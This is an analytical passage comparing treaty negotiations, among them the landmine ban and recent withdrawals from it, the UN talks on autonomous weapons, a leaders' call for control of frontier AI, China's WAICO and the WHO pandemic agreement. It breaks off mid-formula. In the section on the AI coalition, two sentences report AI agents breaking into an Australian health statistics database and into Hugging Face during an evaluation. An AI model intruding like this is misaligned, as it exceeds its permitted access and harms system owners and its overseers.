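The clearest result is the destruction of stockpiles. The parties have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*, from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit. Countries outside the treaty hold most of the remaining stockpiled mines, and Russia has the largest stockpile.

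Open trade in these mines has almost stopped, and about a dozen countries still make them, down from more than 50 before the ban. The treaty is only part of the reason, because the United States had already suspended its exports in 1992 and several other exporters had followed.

The evidence on casualties is less clear. *Landmine Monitor* recorded about 3,500 people killed or injured in 2013, far below the estimates of the 1990s, but more than 6,000 in 2024. The 1990s estimates were extrapolations, while *Landmine Monitor* counts only known cases, so the fall was probably smaller than it looks. Its counts also include casualties from unexploded shells and improvised mines. Myanmar, which never joined the treaty and where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had the most casualties in 2024. This suggests that the ban worked better where governments accepted it, though countries at peace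 were also more likely to accept it.

The ban also seems to have influenced the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for decades the country made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for mine clearance than any other. But this restraint was a matter of policy, and successive presidents changed the policy. President Joe Biden supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in a memo on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographical limits on American use.

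Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine. It has been a party since 2005 to the weaker 1996 protocol, which requires armies to take precautions to protect civilians, yet its forces have contaminated large areas of Ukrainian farmland. Keeping Russia in the negotiation produced rules that it accepted but did not follow when it went to war, so its mine use is hard to blame on the decision to negotiate a ban without the great powers.

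### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and their exits took effect that December. Finland's exit followed in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The treaty had 166 parties before these five countries left.

All five countries gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. ICDS, an Estonian defence institute, describes how a Russian defensive line of more than 800 kilometres in southern Ukraine, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields, helped blunt Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The Baltic states want to be able to build similar defences on their own borders, but they plan to lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts.

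They left in peacetime because a state at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends. That rule trapped Ukraine, which had joined in 2005. It had already broken the ban by using mines and accepting them from the United States, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. It argued that nobody could have foreseen a full-scale Russian invasion when it joined. ICDS finds this argument hard to sustain because the treaty's whole purpose is to restrain armies during wars. The other parties rejected the suspension in December 2025.

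Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) collects the critics' replies. Mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and people in Finland and Poland still find explosives from the Second World War. A group of African countries led by South Africa urged the five to reconsider, 101 Nobel laureates warned against leaving, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the exits could undermine rules that had saved countless lives. The treaty's president later argued that new ratifications had made up for the losses. The new members in 2025 were the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which have no land borders, so they made up for the losses in the number of parties but not in the treaty's military importance.

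The critics have strong evidence about the harm to civilians, but it does not show whether mines slow down an invading army. The success of Russia's defensive line does not show how much anti-personnel mines added, because the line also relied on anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty has never banned.

Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015. In October 2026 a Finnish officer disclosed that the army was looking into buying a million new ones for about €100 million, with production due to start by 2028, according to *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026). The five countries remain parties to the 1996 protocol. Its modest rules on detection and fencing, which once led Canada to leave the forum, are now the main treaty limits on their new mines.

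### The expert talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own once someone switches it on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, so the person using it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

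The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also require new rules on how much control a person must keep over each attack.

Christof Heyns, an independent human rights expert, brought autonomous weapons to the UN's attention in 2013 with a report that warned about machines that could kill without a human decision. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that discussions in the CCW followed in 2014. In 2016 the convention's members set up a group of governmental experts, which has met in most years since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

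The experts could discuss autonomous weapons but had no mandate to write a treaty. At the December 2021 review conference, 40 countries wanted a new law. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to ten more days of meetings. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

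Two years later the members gave the group the more specific job of formulating "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a single draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. It adopted the result on the night of 4–5 September 2026.

The chair described the contents to a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon and on the need for human judgement and control to comply with the laws of war. They also agreed on measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life and on who is responsible for its use. The people using a weapon must be able to understand its likely effects.

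Some of the stronger wording was cut in the last hours of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the removal of references to design and development, ethics, and the predictability and reliability of weapons. Losing the reference to design and development matters most, because a rule that applies only when an army uses a weapon lets companies and governments build it first. Reuters reported that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement and, like Russia, preferred national guidelines to binding international law (The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

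### Five days in November

Support for a treaty had grown considerably before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In August, more than 70 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups. By September the number had reached 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. More than 100 countries wanted a new law of some kind, and in October 163 backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. The three figures measure different things, and it is much easier for a government to vote for a resolution than to commit to a text.

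Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for the same. The United States suggested five years.

Russia used the rules to slow the negotiations. It objected on the first day to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaigners, which pushed the talks into an informal format. It later demanded changes to passages that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, by contrast, were looking for wording everyone could accept.

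Russia had given its reasons in September. Its delegate argued that existing law fully covers these weapons, that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. He also said that discussing them in any other forum would be counterproductive, which is a natural position for a country that can block any decision in this one.

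Several countries besides Russia and the United States preferred a non-binding agreement. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among them. The same report describes European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or at least being open to one, so some of these positions were evidently softer than others. France was trying to combine binding and non-binding rules. China was open to a protocol, but in 2021 it had supported a ban only on using the weapons, which would have left it free to develop them.

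The conference ended on Saturday 21 November. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, though she acknowledged that Guterres had wanted one finished by the end of 2026, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Campaigners were harsher, and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that promotes international law, called it "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer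 robots* (2026).

The new mandate is better than the one from 2021 because the experts now have an agreed text to start from and a deadline. But the countries that removed the stronger wording in September can do so again in 2028. The CCW has not restricted another weapon since the mine protocol of 1996, and its one later protocol, from 2003, deals with explosives left behind after a war.

### Could a treaty on autonomous weapons start elsewhere?

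Campaigners have long proposed the landmine route as the alternative. Norway took the same route for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 94 states signed a ban in December 2008. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that ban, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could probably negotiate one outside the CCW. The 70 CCW parties that want negotiations make up less than two thirds of its 128 members, but the sponsors could invite only governments that had already accepted the aim of a binding treaty, as the landmine treaty's sponsors did for Oslo. It is harder to say what the treaty would achieve.

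Most armies could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much, and their officers knew it. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful to armies, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. The countries most afraid of Russia have just taken back anti-personnel mines after renouncing them, so they are unlikely to renounce a weapon that Russia is developing. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025.

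Compliance with rules on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than compliance with the landmine ban. A government can destroy its stockpiled mines in front of witnesses, but a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one.

A narrower treaty would stand a better chance. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Armies could then keep autonomous defences against missiles and armoured vehicles. A ban on targeting people would also give treaty members a clear rule for refusing exports, which they could enforce without Russian or American consent.

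If supporters of a treaty left the forum, some governments would put less effort into the CCW talks, and Russia could use the split as an excuse to end them. But with the two-year deadline, supporters can reasonably work on the text in Geneva until 2028 while preparing a separate conference in case the talks fail. A credible threat to leave might also make the United States more flexible, because it would have much less influence over a treaty negotiated without it.

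### The call by Finland and Norway

A similar group of countries has begun to organise around frontier AI. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint call with 20 other leaders to keep AI under human control. The text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes requests of three groups:

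- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission signed the text. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, and that the text is not binding and does not define its thresholds. It also contains no call to slow or stop research.

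The call came together quickly and informally. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied to Støre by text within ten minutes to say that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

Its two sponsors have been flexible about the next step. Stubb would like a body similar to the IAEA within the UN, but does not want countries to reject the idea just because it carries the UN's name. Støre thinks the G7 and G20 are more focused (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*). On 28 October, Stubb and Støre held an online meeting with leaders from about 30 countries. Experts from the interested states will study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

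The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch considers all this too timid. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could hold companies liable under existing laws on AI and hacking. He is right that enforcement could start sooner, but in the United States it would depend on the government, which is also the main obstacle to a treaty.

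### What a coalition without the leading AI powers could achieve

The landmine treaty worked without the great powers because its members had tens of millions of their own mines to destroy and their own minefields to clear. The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call have very few frontier developers. If they banned dangerous training runs among themselves, they would give up little and prevent almost no such runs, much like the countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the treaty banning those weapons. The ban also would not keep out American AI agents like the one that got into Australia's health statistics database.

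Shame would also have less effect with AI than it had with mines. American governments could restrict mines because these were a minor weapon that they insisted on needing only in Korea. AI is driving American growth and share prices, and Støre hears President Trump saying that only beating China matters.

The coalition has more influence over American developers through access to its customers than through its example. These developers want to sell in Europe, Canada, Australia and Singapore. If these countries all required the same tests, a company would have good reason to design its testing around them, and it might not create a laxer procedure for other markets. This would cover models on sale but not those a company is still using internally, which can also cause harm. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

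The coalition also has some leverage over the supply of chips, because the Netherlands signed the call and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in theory stop ASML from supplying factories whose chips went to developers that rejected inspection. That threat is not believable now, because ASML depends on American parts, the United States would certainly retaliate, and none of the signatories has proposed anything of the kind. It might become believable after a disaster.

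The members could do other useful work without permission from the United States or China. They could report incidents to each other, pool their testing experts and pay for research on verification. They could also draft a treaty, which would save time if the great powers changed their minds, just as the IAEA's guidelines saved time after Chernobyl.

Members of the coalition can also deal directly with American companies. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Finland joined other governments and leading AI companies in a declaration in Paris. The signatories promised to check whether the strongest models have dangerous abilities and to warn each other when something goes seriously wrong. Such pledges have no legal force, but they may give the coalition information that the American government has not promised to provide.

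Zaghloul observes that President Stubb recently defended Finland's departure from the landmine ban by pointing to Russia, which had never joined it. If a binding AI treaty were limited to these countries, any member that wanted its own frontier developer could justify leaving by pointing to the United States and China. The members would therefore do better to start with duties that benefit them even if outsiders refuse to join, such as testing the models they buy and warning each other about incidents. Limits on development would be conditional on American and Chinese participation.

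## The pandemic agreement after COVID-19 (2021–2026)

On 20 May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. No state can sign it yet, because governments are still arguing over an annex on what countries get in return for sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria. They missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and now aim for May 2027.

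COVID-19 hit every country. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge* (2025) puts the deaths at around seven million, close to the number governments reported, but WHO estimates about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone.

Governments drew different lessons from the pandemic. Rich countries wanted earlier warning of outbreaks, partly because China had been slow to share information about the first cases. Poorer countries wanted a guaranteed supply of vaccines. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while rich countries were already giving boosters.

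### Three and a half years of talks

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, held a special session on a pandemic treaty in late November 2021. Days earlier, scientists in South Africa and Botswana had reported the Omicron variant, and many governments had responded by banning flights from southern Africa. African delegates could therefore cite a recent example of countries suffering for sharing data quickly. On 1 December, the Assembly set up a negotiating body open to all members, with a target date of May 2024.

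The main dispute was over what richer and poorer countries would have to do for each other. The United States and the EU wanted strong duties to monitor for new diseases, according to the Global Health Technologies Coalition (2025), and African countries objected that these were expensive and unfair. Poorer countries asked for money to carry out these duties, but the final text did not fully provide it. The negotiators missed the 2024 target, and the Assembly gave them up to one more year.

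In 2024 the World Health Assembly agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments added a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not objected in time. This was much quicker than waiting for countries to ratify them, but the amendments did not settle who would get vaccines.

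President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and pulled it out of the treaty talks. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The United States had usually been WHO's largest funder, and its departure also left the treaty without the country where Pfizer and Moderna are based.

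The remaining countries finished the main text in April 2025. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) recounts that they agreed manufacturers would set aside a fixed share of production, then spent more than 24 hours at the end negotiating over technology transfer. Developing countries wanted firm duties to share manufacturing know-how, and others wanted sharing to be voluntary. They compromised on transfer "as mutually agreed", which in practice lets a company refuse.

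Le Poidevin (2025) reported in *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* that Slovakia, whose prime minister was sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, then forced a committee vote on 19 May. The committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* lists 11 abstentions: Bulgaria, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, Jamaica, the Netherlands, Paraguay, Poland, Russia and Slovakia. Italy cited national sovereignty, and Poland wanted to review the text at home first. Another 59 members, including the United States, did not vote. The full Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus the next day.

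The sovereignty objection had little basis in the text, which expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

### Why no state can sign

The treaty's Article 12 creates a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, but leaves most of the details to an annex. Signing can begin only after the Assembly has adopted that annex, according to the resolution reproduced by WHO (2025).

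Governments could have done what they did for the ozone layer in 1985, when they adopted a framework convention first and negotiated the limits on chemicals later. The pandemic treaty would then have entered into force sooner, but rich countries would have secured the surveillance duties they wanted while poorer countries waited for vaccine guarantees that might never come. Tying the surveillance duties to the vaccine guarantees protects the poorer countries' bargaining position, but it delays everything else in the treaty.

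A working group began work on the annex in July 2025. It missed the May 2026 deadline and asked for another year, with the option of finishing at a special session in 2026, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Its ninth meeting ended on 13 November without agreement, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

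The treaty will enter into force 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. WHO's tobacco convention, the only earlier treaty adopted under the same article of its constitution, needed 40 ratifications and took 21 months to enter into force. At that pace, the pandemic agreement would take effect in early 2029 even if governments met their new deadline.

### From a sample to a vaccine

The proposed system would work roughly as follows:

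1. A country detects a pathogen, identifies it and assesses whether it could cause a pandemic.
2. The country notifies WHO.
3. It makes samples and the pathogen's genetic sequence available through approved laboratories and databases.
4. Each sample and sequence carries a permanent identifier, so that others can trace its use.
5. Companies and researchers use the material to develop vaccines, treatments and tests.
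6. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer offers WHO a target of 20% of its output as it is being produced. It donates at least 10% of output and reserves the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.
7. WHO distributes the products according to need.

A company making 100 million doses a month would thus offer WHO 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. Nobody has settled exactly who must take part. Munoz Tellez (2025) cites an expert definition of manufacturers that includes universities, non-profits and state-owned bodies as well as companies.

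Governments broadly agree on the first four steps but not on whether to make them legal duties, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Many rich countries want to require countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. The EU worries that a government might otherwise keep quiet because it sees no active risk. Other countries reply that a virus found in remote wildlife may not threaten anyone, and want to assess the risk before having to report it.

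They also disagree about when benefits should start. Some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause a serious international outbreak short of a pandemic, but want to promise vaccines only for a pandemic emergency. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people without becoming a pandemic. A similar outbreak would not trigger the 20% share, so the countries most likely to supply such samples have good reason to object.

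The hardest dispute is over contracts. After the July 2026 session, Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that rich countries wanted users to be able to access pathogen genetic sequences anonymously, without signing enforceable standard contracts with WHO. A company could then develop a vaccine from a country's data without anyone knowing that it owed something in return.

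This matters because a genetic sequence can now replace a physical sample. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and American government scientists had settled on a vaccine design without needing a sample from China.

African countries have proposed what they call a federated model, in which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). A manufacturer would get access only after accepting the supplier's terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Algeria, speaking for the African group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience".

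The argument for open access is that scientists tracking an outbreak cannot wait for contract negotiations. A company that dislikes a contract may also find the same sequence in another database. But identifying users need not slow research much. GISAID, the database scientists used most for COVID-19 sequences, already required them to register under their own names and accept its terms. A sensible compromise might let researchers register quickly and require a contract only from those who make products. It would work only if all the main databases applied it.

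### The influenza contracts of 2011

WHO has used contracts of this kind for influenza for 15 years. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia expected that it could not afford such vaccines in a pandemic. After four years of talks, the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

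The framework is a non-binding resolution, but the contracts under it are binding. Laboratories in WHO's influenza network share viruses on standard terms. To get a virus, a vaccine maker outside the network must sign an agreement with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For instance, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also contribute to its costs, with a combined target of about $28 million a year.

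By the late 2010s the contracts covered roughly 400 million doses of vaccine for a future pandemic. Because each company signed its own contract, WHO did not have to wait for parliaments to ratify an agreement. The same method could bind an American vaccine maker even though the United States has left WHO, unless the US government forbade the company to sign.

The contracts are untested in an emergency because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009. They also might not stop a government from keeping vaccines at home. India restricted vaccine exports in 2021 when its COVID-19 cases surged, which cut off the main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines.

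The framework also has a more basic gap, because its contracts cover physical samples but not sequences. In 2013 a team including Novartis built a vaccine virus for another strain of bird flu from a sequence that Chinese scientists had put online. WHO could persuade companies to sign because its laboratories held samples they needed. If the new annex lets anyone download sequences anonymously, WHO will lose much of that leverage, and the 20% share may apply mainly to companies that volunteer.

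### Access to AI in return for rules

Developing countries are making a similar demand about AI. In return for accepting safety duties, they want computing power, models and training for their people. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, warns that these countries could supply data, energy, minerals and customers while the gains go to companies in two countries. AI may also take jobs from economies that export office and software services.

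Poorer countries have less bargaining power over AI than they had in the pandemic talks. A vaccine maker may need a virus sequence from a particular country, but a company in California can train a frontier model without the help of most governments. Poorer countries can offer to not host what others have banned, but this promise is worth little while a few countries have most of the world's compute. It would be worth more if developers could escape a treaty by building data centres in countries with cheap electricity, much as growing CFC use in India and China made their membership of the ozone treaty worth paying for.

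The form of access would matter for safety. A treaty could reserve computing time for its members, or let them use models running in another country's data centres. A supplier could cut off either kind of access if a member broke the rules, but it could not take back an open-weight model. Handing out open-weight models would therefore give countries no continuing reason to comply. Governments that feared foreign control, however, would prefer these models because no supplier could withdraw them.

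Görgen describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for a US-led international forum that would set AI standards and make access to the technology depend on following them. Unlike the pandemic annex, this would let the United States, as the main supplier, set the terms.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China offers cooperation on different terms through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan, Kenya and Ethiopia, according to RIA Novosti. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* notes that no major Western democracy signed. The article interprets Brazil's membership as a hedge, because the Brazilian government is also promoting an AI law modelled on the EU's.

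WAICO has a firmer legal basis than a summit declaration because its founding agreement is a treaty that states must ratify or otherwise accept. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is not a UN agency, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony.

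China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. On 9 November, Xinhua reported that China was the first to ratify and that the number of founding members had reached 38. China was still working to get the organisation running at that point. Russia accepted the agreement by government decree later that month. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the decree and may have confused the two dates.

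WAICO's published aims are mostly about sharing technology. It is meant to help members exchange expertise, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and education projects. At the launch, President Xi Jinping also promised developing countries thousands of AI training places. A Chinese official separately offered the world high-performance open-source models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

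Chinese officials want safe AI too, but none of WAICO's published aims would require a member to limit a model, admit inspectors or report an incident. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* adds that the agreement stresses that participation does not depend on a country's political system or values. WAICO thus promises benefits while requiring little in return, which helps explain why 38 countries joined within four months.

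Members can still support stricter rules elsewhere. South Africa, for example, also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. But a treaty that offered poorer countries access in return for limits would have to offer more than they could already get from China. The obvious candidate is compute, because China can give away copies of a model much more easily than it can spare advanced chips. Most of the compute that a treaty could share is in the United States, whose government does not want such a treaty.

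## Fast and slow treaty-making compared

Four of the eight negotiations since 1921 produced a text within about a year of a shock or of a political decision to negotiate. Three took longer, and the attempt to control atomic energy produced no treaty.

| | Trigger event | From trigger to text | Earlier work | Essential states | Verification | Condition in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
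| Battleships | no single event; cost of a naval race | 86 days from the first session | 22 years, without result | United States, Britain, Japan | own observation, notices | ended in 1936 |
| Atomic energy | Hiroshima, 1945 | no agreed text | under 1 year | United States, Soviet Union | international ownership (proposed) | never agreed |
| Test ban | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | 9 months | 4 years | United States, Soviet Union | each side's own instruments | in force |
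| Nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 months | 2 years on guidelines, 22 on model texts | main nuclear-power states | none | in force |
| Ozone | Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | 28 months | 11 years, including research | United States, European Community | government reports, air sampling | in force, much expanded |
| Chemical weapons | Halabja attack, 1988 | about 4 years | about 20 years | United States, Soviet Union | inspections | in force, some violations |
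| Landmines | no single event; Canada's call, 1996 | 11 months | 16 years of weaker rules | none | government reports | in force, five members have left |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, 2020 | over 5 years | 13 years, on influenza | makers of vaccines, suppliers of samples | not settled | not yet open for signature |

How long a negotiation took depends on the starting date used. The test ban took almost five years from the first talks, and governments had set the deadline for an ozone protocol before they knew about the Antarctic ozone hole.

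### Do crises produce treaties?

Governments may accept binding rules on AI only after a crisis, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House. They argue that neither the United States nor China now gains enough from binding itself. A disaster would raise the cost of doing nothing and briefly weaken those who usually block rules. Whether anything lasting followed would depend on four factors:

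- **Framing:** people see the incident as a shared threat rather than an isolated failure.
- **Authority:** someone whom others accept as legitimate can take decisions quickly.
- **Pathways:** institutions and procedures already exist to turn decisions into action.
- **Incentives:** the main actors gain enough from the new rules to keep them.

The argument's premise is that governments rarely agree on lasting rules through foresight alone, though there are exceptions. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list successful early bans on blinding lasers, on nuclear weapons in space and on military bases in Antarctica, but add that armies find it easier to give up weapons they do not yet rely on. Companies and armies already rely on AI, so these bans offer limited encouragement.

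Chernobyl is the best evidence that a shock can change what governments will accept. But Wilkinson and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that Cold War tensions had blocked the accident treaties, since experts from both blocs had already agreed on guidelines. The Cuban missile crisis changed less and left the dispute over inspections unresolved.

None of the three crises that the paper examines most closely led quickly to a treaty. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks must hold. Most large economies follow Basel III, but it is not a treaty. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed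 internationally. The paper's example of failure is COVID-19, and it attributes that failure to disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts and a weak WHO.

This is better evidence that crises lead to new institutions and standards than that they lead to binding international law. The list of conditions also changes within the paper. It starts with four factors, then adds equal harm to all the major powers in its lessons from the three crises and new technology for controlling AI in its conclusion. With so few cases and a changing list, almost any outcome could fit the paper's account.

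Existing institutions can speed up a treaty that their members already want, but they cannot create that support. They clearly helped after Chernobyl. WHO's members, however, took more than five years to agree on a treaty, although its assembly had the power to adopt one. Supporters of the landmine ban succeeded by leaving the existing forum.

Authority also works differently between countries, because no official can overrule the United States or China in a treaty negotiation the way a finance ministry can overrule individual banks in a banking crisis. Incentives are therefore the most important of the four factors. But governments usually agree to rules that benefit them, so pointing to incentives explains little without answering the harder question of what makes a rule worth accepting.

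Several severe shocks led to much less treaty-making than their scale would suggest. Neither Hiroshima nor the 2014 Ebola outbreak led to a treaty, and the Fukushima disaster led only to a political declaration.

Studying only the shocks that came before treaties would therefore make crises seem more likely to produce them than they are. Working back from the 1986 accident treaties, for example, turns up Chernobyl but misses the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to no such treaty. The eight negotiations in the table have a similar bias, because governments at least tried to reach an agreement in all of them. A fair estimate of how often crises produce treaties would have to start from a list of disasters, including those that led to no negotiations.

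Arms control does not always need a crisis. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that it has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) points to domestic political change as another cause. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make agreements between rivals possible. The chemical weapons talks fit this idea fairly well, because the Soviet position on inspections changed under Gorbachev before the attack on Halabja.

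### How much was already on paper

Two of the four fast settlements built on earlier texts: the test ban on the Western draft of 1962, and the accident treaties on the IAEA's guidelines. The five powers had no joint draft for the naval treaty, but they could start from Hughes's plan. Only the landmine ban went from a call for a treaty to a finished text in under a year without a suitable draft to start from, though years of work on weaker mine rules had made the arguments familiar.

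Earlier work cannot replace agreement on the main bargain, as the long talks on chemical weapons and pandemics both showed.

### Other explanations

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree. Three governments decided most of the naval treaty, and two decided the test ban. But the atomic talks of 1946 failed even though they also depended on only two governments, so having few parties is not enough.

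Rough equality between rivals helps explain the difference. Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946, whereas the main parties to the naval treaty and the test ban all had the weapons in question. Equality mattered much less for ozone and reactor accidents, where countries were not competing for military advantage.

AI may not offer that equality. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would give each other advance notice of large training runs but could still carry them out. Both might accept this if neither expected a lead to last. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would lose by giving notice, so it would have no reason to take part.

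Duties that require states to give up little, like those in the accident treaties and the landmine ban, are more common among the successes than equality is. Lamberth and Scharre make the same point by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but of the two, states have banned only chemical weapons worldwide, because they are less useful in war.

Substitutes such as large cruisers, underground tests and HFCs also made several agreements easier to reach, though often with drawbacks. A substitute can make a treaty possible by letting states continue much of what they were doing. An AI treaty that limited large training runs might likewise lead developers to work harder on improving existing models.

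### Why monitoring is so difficult

Another advantage of battleships and open-air nuclear tests was that rivals could detect them without inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's general theory (*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019), an arms control deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but the same monitoring may expose secrets that a rival could use in a war. If no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, they will keep arming even though a deal would save them both money.

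Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Without inspectors, and leaving out the discount for future gains, a deal can hold only if

(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

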